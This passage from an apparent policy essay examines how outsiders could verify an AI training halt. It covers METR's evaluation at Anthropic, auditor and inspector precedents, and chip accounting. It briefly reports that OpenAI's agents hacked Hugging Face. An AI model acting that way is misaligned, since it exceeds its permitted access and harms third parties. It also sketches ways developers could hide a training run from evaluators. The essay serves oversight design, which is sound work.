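| Review of the automated-research section of the same risk report, 5 November | A private version of the report and other internal data | Redact non-public information |
| Summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Remote use of the model and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit it; METR approved the final version |

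Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they began the review under older terms and expected later work to have different ones. Boero reports that, under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still remove information, as it did in November. METR (2026) drafted the Mythos 5.2 summary and Anthropic could then edit it, which makes the summary closer to a joint statement than to an inspector's report.

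No statute requires Anthropic to keep METR on its premises, so the company can end METR's access. Doing so during a halt would look suspicious, which gives the evaluator some protection. An agreement could strengthen that protection by requiring the company to announce any loss of access within a day or two and letting the evaluator publish its own account of the reasons. Without such terms, the company could quietly let the arrangement lapse at the end of a contract.

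### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed example of this kind of work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Although METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than checking a halt, many of the records it used would also be useful for checking one.

METR's work with Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided: measurements of pre-training and of reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards a model for good answers; the training compute spent on each; benchmark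 scores for internal models; forecasts; and interviews. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could date models that the public never saw.

METR's access to Anthropic was limited. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR had no unrestricted access to internal systems. So METR relied mainly on what Anthropic's staff gave and told it. This may be good enough for a study of research speed, since Anthropic had offered the access and, unlike a company breaking a halt, had no obvious reason to hide a whole project.

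Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

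METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence was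 defensible, but it gave readers a different impression from the figures behind it. An announcement that a company has "paused" training could mislead in the same way, and an evaluator with access to the internal version could point this out.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which they thought those models had plausibly crossed. If a law tied a halt to such a threshold, whether the halt had already begun would depend on how that disagreement was resolved.

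### Reading a report with the evidence removed

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and tell readers which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which is directly relevant to how fast progress could become.

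Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR noted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The published benchmark analysis supports the claim that progress has sped up but doesn't establish by how much. The 80 per cent attributed to AI is an expert guess that outsiders have little means of testing. Amodei had argued since September that AI was accelerating its own development, so the headline finding also supported Anthropic's case for legislation. It therefore isn't clear that the finding embarrassed the company, and supposed embarrassment is a weak reason to trust it more.

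Suppose an outsider initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a company is secretly training during a halt, and an honest company would receive a clean report 95 per cent of the time. If the evaluator would miss a secret run 20 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the probability of cheating from 50 to about 17 per cent. If the evaluator would miss it 60 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 39 per cent. The two reports might be worded identically, so a reader needs the evidence behind them to judge how likely the evaluator was to miss something. Without it, the reader has to guess from the evaluator's reputation.

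A company could protect most of its secrets and still let the evaluator publish what readers need to know about a halt. The evaluator could state how many clusters it checked, who extracted the logs, what share of the chip-hours it could account for, and which requests the company refused. These facts reveal little about how to train a better model. Total compute is more sensitive, but percentages would often be enough. A halt agreement should therefore bar the company from redacting these facts. Officials could also see the unredacted version of the report. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena it.

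### The case against METR as a check

Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, attacking METR's independence, size and lack of authority. The essay appeared on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The free tokens are also worth a lot of money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the parties understood from the start where the money would go, but admits having no proof.

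METR's public answer is that its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, and that it refuses company money. These measures deal with direct payment better than with friendship, shared offices or future jobs. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator more willing to accuse a friend. Gyges's suggestion that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly seems cheap and sensible. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also describes wider questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

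The complaint about staff is that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks only a tiny fraction of METR's employees evaluate models, but METR's own page lists 27 technical staff, so the fraction may not be tiny. The number of people needed depends on the task. Six people cannot follow everything Anthropic does, but they could plausibly read the job logs each day and investigate the largest unexplained entries. They would be much too few to review every experiment under a research ban, or to cover five companies at once.

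The strongest objection to relying on embedded evaluators to verify a halt is that they lack authority. Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them, and that Anthropic could have given an auditor enforceable powers by contract. Anthropic replies that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" without reducing it, and it has given up its veto over publication. Giving up the veto answers the fear that METR would have to stay silent, but METR still can't force Anthropic to hand over documents or stop a training run. Amodei has since proposed federal legislation that would cover embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Such a law could give evaluators the authority they now lack.

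### What bank examiners can do

Gyges considers Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors badly misleading. Federal examiners of American national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which employs them, keeps permanent teams at the largest banks. It can order a bank to stop a practice and can remove its officers. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Examiners can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they don't imprison people themselves, though Gyges's wording might suggest they do.

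The banks pay for all this through compulsory fees. They can't choose their examiners or withhold the fee after a bad report, so the payment gives them little influence. An AI evaluator could take company money on the same terms if a public body collected the fees and appointed the evaluator.

Legal power doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it. The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of the bank and concluded a month later that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. Bank examiners also generally keep their findings confidential. METR has much less power, but it can tell the public if Anthropic withholds evidence. A redacted report might be more useful than a secret examination to a foreign government that wants to know whether training has stopped.

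### When the audited firm picks its auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides experimental evidence on what happens when a company selects and pays the person who checks it. The study covered industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired its own auditor from the private market.

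The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants over two years. They left about half under the existing system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. They checked the audits in both groups against repeat measurements made soon afterwards at the same plants.

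Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many auditors had reported values just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came largely from the rules and not from honest people replacing dishonest ones.

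Under the old system, a clean report gave the regulator almost no information. Of every 100 plants, 93 had clean reports, and if every reported violation was real, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. That is 56 per cent, compared with 59 per cent of all plants.

METR differs from the Gujarat auditors because it takes no fee from the company and has more reputation to lose. But Anthropic chose METR, and continued access may work somewhat like a fee, because an evaluator that loses access can no longer do the work. The Gujarat experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements or central payment. Repeat measurement might be the easiest part to copy for a halt. A second team could take a random sample of job logs each month and check them from the beginning without seeing the first team's conclusions. Random assignment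 would be harder at present, because few organisations have the skills for the work.

### Relying on the company's own staff: the Boeing 737 MAX

An evaluator with strong legal powers can still fail if it relies on company employees for information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets selected Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA delegates this work because it has too few engineers to check everything itself, and AI regulators face the same shortage.

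Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee published its final report on the crashes in September 2020. In one of Boeing's simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of these representatives said they faced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

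Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA a say in whom Boeing appoints and by forbidding managers to interfere with the appointees. It kept the delegation, probably because the FAA could not manage without it.

During a halt, it would be a mistake to let the company's engineers extract the logs and hand over a summary, because even honest engineers might leave out a cluster that their manager described as irrelevant. An evaluator should run the searches personally, with permissions that the company cannot narrow without leaving a record. Employees can still explain what the logs mean.

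### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

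1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
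4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

The first two layers consist of company staff and carry the risk seen at Boeing. The external auditor adds an outside view, but the signatories did not create a public body to appoint or pay the auditor. If each company hires its own, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The reports go to the company's board, so a troubling finding could stay inside the company unless the auditor also has a right to publish.

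The accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training or to tell outsiders when it resumes. The layers could still provide much of what is needed to check a halt, since a company that monitors its models during training needs a record of what it is training.

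### Checking the pauses that companies announce

Companies have begun to announce pauses before anyone has agreed how to check them. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive also described a pause at the company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that by September both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

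Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries about the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. A pause is a better subject for an audit, provided the company says exactly what it has stopped. An outsider could then look for the following evidence:

| Claim to confirm | Records | People to interview |
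|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had meant to start pre-training earlier | Run plans, chip reservations and data reviews dated before the announcement | The head of pre-training and the staff who schedule chips |
| Anthropic has not started | Job logs from all clusters and cloud accounts, saved model copies, electricity readings | Engineers on call for the clusters |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in capabilities research | The model's internal release date and the research teams' usage logs | Researchers on those teams |
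| OpenAI stopped or slowed reinforcement learning | Weekly chip-hours before and after, dated copies of model weights | Engineers who run this training and the staff who set the conditions for restarting |

Anthropic's claim to have delayed the run is harder to confirm than the claim that the run hasn't started. If the data or the chips would not have been ready before January, the company could announce a delay without changing its schedule. Plans written before anyone discussed the delay are the best evidence of when the run would otherwise have started. An evaluator should interview the planners and the schedulers separately, and ask each when they first heard the new date.

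The permitted research could also hide an early start to the run. Suppose Anthropic had set aside 100,000 chips for the run, each about as fast as an H100. Over six weeks, they would provide about 100 million chip-hours, enough for 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. The company has presumably put the chips to other use, so the evaluator would need to check how that time was spent and whether several "small" experiments were in fact one large run, with each continuing to train the same model from the last one's saved weights.

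Even a genuine delay may achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled this one as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. An evaluator who confirmed that Anthropic kept its word would not have shown that AI progress slowed by six weeks.

For OpenAI, the evaluator would first have to establish whether the company meant a pause or a slowdown. A slowdown needs a baseline, such as the average weekly chip-hours in the two months before the incident, and the company should not be free to pick an unusually busy month. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time producing answers for the training software to score, which can look like ordinary inference. A change in the model's weights is a clearer sign of training. The company can compute a digital fingerprint of each saved model, and any further training would alter it. The evaluator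 also needs the full list of saved models and the logs of the runs that created them, because engineers could have trained a copy other than the one checked.

METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved, reasoned and worked together. Confirming the pause would take a separate examination of OpenAI's training records.

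## How far a government's own declaration can be relied on

A worldwide halt would begin with each government declaring the chips, data centres and training runs on its territory. National regulators would then do most of the daily checking, because they are already in the country, and would send their findings abroad. A foreign government reading those findings would have to ask how much the regulator's own government influenced them, just as an outsider reading an evaluator's report on Anthropic has to ask how much Anthropic influenced it.

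### What a clean report is worth

A simple model can separate a regulator's skill from its honesty. Let p be an outsider's estimate, before any report arrives, of the chance of a breach. Let d be the chance that the regulator would detect a breach, and r the chance that it would report a breach it had detected. Assume for now that the regulator never raises a false alarm.

A country in breach still gets a clean report unless its regulator both detects the breach and reports it. The chance of a breach together with a clean report is therefore p(1 − dr). A country that complies always gets a clean report, which happens with probability 1 − p. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives the chance of a breach after a clean report:

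p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)

The table applies the formula to an outsider who starts with a 20 per cent suspicion (p = 0.2). The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured d or r for a training halt.

| Verifier | d | r | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and candid | 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| Skilled but usually silent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18.5% |
| Perfect detection but usually silent | 1.0 | 0.1 | 18.4% |
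| Limited skill but candid | 0.5 | 0.95 | 11.6% |

A clean report from a skilled and candid regulator removes most of a foreign government's suspicion. If the same regulator would report only one in ten of the breaches it found, its clean report would be almost worthless, and better equipment would not change that. An inspector who misses half of all breaches but reports the rest is far more useful. Allowing for false alarms changes little. If one compliant country in twenty were wrongly accused, the chance that a breach had occurred despite the candid regulator's clean report would rise from 3.5 to 3.7 per cent.

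Repeated clean reports may not help either, because a regulator that conceals a state programme this year will probably conceal it next year for the same reasons. If r = 0.1 means that one regulator in ten always tells the truth about its government and the other nine never do, ten clean reports in a row would still leave a suspicion of 18.4 per cent.

The same regulator can have a high r when a private company breaks the halt and a low r when the government does. A company that secretly trains a model during a halt defies its own government as well as foreigners. The officials who catch it can expect credit, and the company cannot dismiss them. If the government itself ordered the training, the regulator would have to accuse its own superiors, who can dismiss its staff and classify the evidence. They may also keep inspectors out of the laboratory, which would lower d too. When a company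 trains with the government's quiet approval, r is probably somewhere in between.

A foreign reader does not know which of these cases applies. Suppose the 20 per cent suspicion divides equally between a private breach, with r at 0.95, and a state breach, with r at 0.1. If d is 0.9 for both, a clean report lowers the total to about 11.7 per cent, and about 86 per cent of what remains is suspicion of a state breach. A good national regulator can thus largely reassure other states about its companies while leaving them nearly as worried as before about its government.

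### Nuclear declarations and Iraq's secret programme

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors check what it has declared. The IAEA calls these checks nuclear safeguards. They became narrow, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). Inspectors normally visited only declared sites, and within them only the "strategic points" that the agency and the state had agreed on. Within these limits the system worked well, and no state diverted a significant amount of declared material. But the agency paid almost no attention to undeclared material, although its agreements gave it the right and the duty to cover that too.

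Iraq took advantage of inspectors' reliance on its own declarations. At Al Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, IAEA inspectors visited two research reactors and a fuel laboratory, while Iraqi scientists in other buildings separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Iraq was also building or running larger plants elsewhere, none of which it declared. The IAEA discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping rights of access. Iraq's concealment continued even then, according to a British statement in the record of that year's IAEA general conference.

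Much of what Iraq had declared was true. Rosenthal and colleagues note that it properly declared the uranium concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. For the secret programme it used more than 100 tons of concentrate from its own plant at Al Qaim, so an inspector who checked every declared drum would have found nothing wrong.

Iraq was not legally required to report some of what it kept from the IAEA. The rules did not require a state to tell the IAEA where it produced uranium concentrate, or how much. Nor did a state have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could nearly finish a large factory without breaking the rules. Supplier countries did not have to tell the IAEA about the specialised equipment they sold.

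A training halt would have similar gaps wherever its reporting duties began at a threshold. For example, a government could build many clusters that each stay within Scher and colleagues' sixteen-chip limit, without reporting them. If a data centre had to be declared only once its chips were running, a government could fill it with chips and leave them switched off without declaring it.

The IAEA's member states took six years to agree on a remedy. A state can add the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997, to its existing agreement. The state must then report nuclear research, manufacturing and exports that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors may enter any building on a declared site, and they can ask to go elsewhere if they have a question or find an inconsistency. They may also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few microscopic particles can reveal that somebody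 enriched uranium nearby.

These changes allowed the agency to move from checking that a state's declaration was correct toward checking that it was complete. It could now look at the state's nuclear activity as a whole and see whether its elements were consistent with one another. If a state made more centrifuge parts than its declared plants could use, for instance, inspectors had a reason to ask where the rest had gone.

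For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in only 75 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. For 92 others with comprehensive agreements, it could conclude this only for declared material. Sixty-one of those 92 had the Additional Protocol in force, but the agency had not finished looking for undeclared activity there. It drew no conclusion for another 15 states, whose older agreements did not give it enough to reach one.

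As recognised nuclear powers, the United States and China accept IAEA safeguards by voluntary offer, and the agency's conclusion for them covers only selected facilities. The IAEA has therefore never checked a complete account of the nuclear material held by either of the two governments that matter most to a training halt.

### South Africa's declaration and the years spent checking it

A government's account of its own secret programme can also be true. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and had dismantled them by the time its safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991. A month later it sent the IAEA its first inventory, which included a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the inventory did not mention a weapons programme. Kelley (2023), the weapons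 engineer on the IAEA team, explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa had no duty to say what the uranium had been for.

Inspectors could test the declared quantity because enrichment separates uranium isotopes without creating or destroying them. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope in its product and leaves less of it in the waste. The uranium-235 entering the plant must therefore equal the amount in the product and the waste, plus any losses and whatever remains in the equipment. If South Africa had secretly kept enough for a bomb, its declared figures should not have balanced.

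In 1992 the IAEA's team reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium accounts of both of South Africa's enrichment plants. The inspectors then went through thousands of records from the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material, to check when it had run, when it had stood idle and how much uranium it had lost to unusual chemical reactions. By September 1993 they had made 22 missions and more than 150 inspections. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the pilot plant's account now balanced within normal uncertainty, and the amount South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The team had not yet resolved the second plant's discrepancy, which it considered less urgent because that plant made only low-enriched uranium.

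Pressure from the inspectors' questions also contributed to President F. W. de Klerk's decision to reveal the weapons programme in March 1993. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the team asked about a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad where people serviced vehicles. After the disclosure, South Africa let inspectors visit every site they asked to see and interview the people who had worked there. Kelley reports that its declarations about weapons were "true as far as could be determined".

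That qualification matters because the government had destroyed most of the classified documents in the week before the announcement. It had also kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices. The IAEA could audit the bomb material closely, but for some other parts of the programme it had to rely on interviews, surviving components and handwritten lists.

The IAEA finished verifying the correctness of the first inventory by 1995. It did not draw its broader conclusion, that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, until 2010. Verification in another country might take less time, because the Additional Protocol did not exist for the first few years and much of the later work concerned drums of mixed waste. Even so, a ten-year halt could end before inspectors reached the same confidence.

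South Africa also wanted to be believed, so it cooperated and opened sites it had no duty to open. A government that planned to go on cheating would not do that. The case is more useful as a guide to the records an honest government would need to keep. For AI, these would include job logs, purchase records and electricity readings from before the halt. A government that deleted them for security reasons might later be unable to prove that its declaration was true.

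In 2002 Iraq submitted a new declaration, which said that its nuclear programme had not materially changed since 1998. The IAEA (2002) found Iraq's account of the years up to 1998 consistent with its own conclusions, but could not yet confirm the account of the years since. Iraq then cooperated extensively, and Kelley writes that the agency thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme remained. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. They had other motives and suspicions, so the nuclear declaration may not have decided the matter. But when a government has lied before, its opponents will see a high probability that its next declaration is false, and even a clean inspection report may not lower that probability enough to satisfy them.

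### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

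In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 they presented this explanation to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible. Local doctors had seen evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores, but the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes, which they published after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the model's terms, d was high because people inside the country had detected the problem, but the state kept r close to zero.

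From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged annual declarations about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part but left out its weapons programme. No inspector had the right to visit sites to check the declarations. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

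The declaration system did not expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, described it after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Their evidence was strong, but it came fifteen years after the accident and depended on access to the city that the Soviet government had never allowed.

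Research on AI methods is much like this programme in that legitimate and forbidden work can use the same equipment, and a small team can do important work inside an ordinary institute. Large-scale training is easier to detect, though not through a local outbreak of disease.

### Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a better precedent. It requires governments to report how much of each ozone-destroying chemical they produce and use. One of these chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers once used in insulating foam. Governments agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010, and their reports indicated that they had. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected, probably because somebody was making it again.

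*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to locate the source. Readings there rise above the background level when the wind comes from a place that is releasing CFC-11. The researchers used weather models to trace where each sample of air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best explain the readings.

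Eastern China released an estimated 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of about 3,000 tonnes either way. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The region's increase made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and new production was the likely cause. Nobody could confidently trace the rest, because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough.

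Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their pre-2013 level of about 5,000 tonnes a year, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). Old foam still leaks CFC-11, so emissions would not have fallen to zero even if all production had stopped. The sequence suggests that publicity led to enforcement, though it cannot establish how much of the decline was due to the publicity.

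Unlike the Soviet declarations, China's reports may have been wrong because the government did not know about the factories. The weak point would then have been detection (d). Foreign scientists could detect the emissions without anyone's permission, and they had good reason to publish. Such measurements can also support a government's account, as *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found for a related chemical.

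The treaty also has a standing panel of scientists to examine such findings. The panel's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) examined the episode, and its next full review is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. Even so, some other reported figures are still inaccurate. Air measurements indicate that in 2023 eastern China emitted about 4,700 tonnes more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than the 900 tonnes China reported for the whole country.

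### Chips, training runs and algorithms

In these cases, reports were more reliable when others could measure a physical quantity, when separate records could be compared, when outsiders had routine access, and when errors had consequences for whoever made them. South Africa's declaration eventually met the first three conditions, and the government had a strong interest in being believed. CFC-11 met the first condition so well that foreigners could find the error without entering China. The Soviet biological declarations met almost none of the four. The table applies these conditions to what a government might declare under a training halt.

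| Condition | Chips | Training runs | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can measure a physical quantity | Largely: inspectors can count chips, and big sites need a lot of power | Weakly: power use reveals activity but not its purpose | No |
| Separate records cross-check | Yes, if makers and shippers are independent of the government | Partly: job logs, electricity readings and customers' bills | Rarely: code histories and staff accounts |
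| Outsiders have routine access | No rival state has it | Evaluators at a few companies, by consent | Even less than for training runs |
| An error carries a cost | For companies, under some national laws; for states, only if others impose one | The same | The same, but errors are harder to prove |

Chips are the most promising item to declare. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that controls are easier to place on chips than on data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects. A chip account could work somewhat like South Africa's uranium account. The number of chips a country has bought or made should equal the number in its data centres plus those it has exported, scrapped or lost.

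Suppose the manufacturers' records show that a country received a million chips, each about as fast as an H100. The country declares 950,000 in working data centres and 45,000 scrapped. That leaves 5,000 missing, or 0.5 per cent, a gap that clerical errors might explain. At the speed assumed earlier, those 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about two and a third days. South Africa had hundreds of kilograms of bomb-grade uranium and needed tens of kilograms for each weapon, so a missing bomb would have caused a large discrepancy in its account. An account of chips would have to be far more exact than one of uranium to rule out a forbidden run.

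The records used to check a government's declaration must be independent of that government. If a foreign manufacturer made the chips, its sales figures can expose a false declaration. But the government of a country that makes its own chips could remove the same chips from both the factory's records and the data centre's inventory, so inspectors would need to watch the factories too.

Training runs are harder to check, because they emit no telltale gas and use the same chips as inference. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation. They think rules on what data centres compute could not be verified if governments adopted them today, but probably could be after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread a large training run over many small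 sites with little loss of efficiency.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are also fairly hopeful about the longer term. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and describe six largely separate ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use devices attached to them. The others depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could set up these three soonest, but nobody knows how effective they would be against a determined state. The technical methods could be more precise, but states could probably evade them until engineers develop them much further.

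A government's declaration about its algorithms is little more than a promise. A better training method may be a few hundred lines of code or an idea in one researcher's head. Copying it uses up no material, so inspectors have no quantities to reconcile, and deleting one copy does not prove that nobody kept another. Staff can contradict a false declaration, as Pasechnik did, but a government cannot prove a true one with witnesses it has chosen. A halt that depended on states declaring their algorithms would have the same main weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

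Penalties are the condition that governments could improve most quickly. A national declaration could consist of separate returns from every company and data centre, each signed by a named official who is liable for errors. To falsify the total, the government would have to alter many returns or persuade many people to lie, and some of them might reveal it. Signed returns would not expose a secret state laboratory that filed none. Who checks the returns also matters, because auditors paid by the firms they audit have a poor record.

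### Why a false declaration can still be useful

The argument for collecting declarations even from a government that nobody trusts is that others can check them for lies. As with a company's signed statement, this works only if the declaration is precise. "This building contains 8,000 chips, and none of them ran a training job in March" gives an inspector several things to test.

North Korea made a mistake of this kind in 1992. In its first declaration to the IAEA, it said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single campaign using a few dozen damaged fuel elements. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and wiped dust from the equipment. Plutonium slowly produces americium after separation, so chemists can estimate when it was separated. As Rosenthal and colleagues recount, the samples pointed to several campaigns. North Korea refused the IAEA's request to see two suspected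 waste sites. In 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

The agency needed to show only that North Korea's declaration did not match the samples and that the government would not let inspectors resolve the difference. It did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb or how much plutonium it had. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Under such a rule, a false chip count would be a breach even if no one could discover what the missing chips had been used for.

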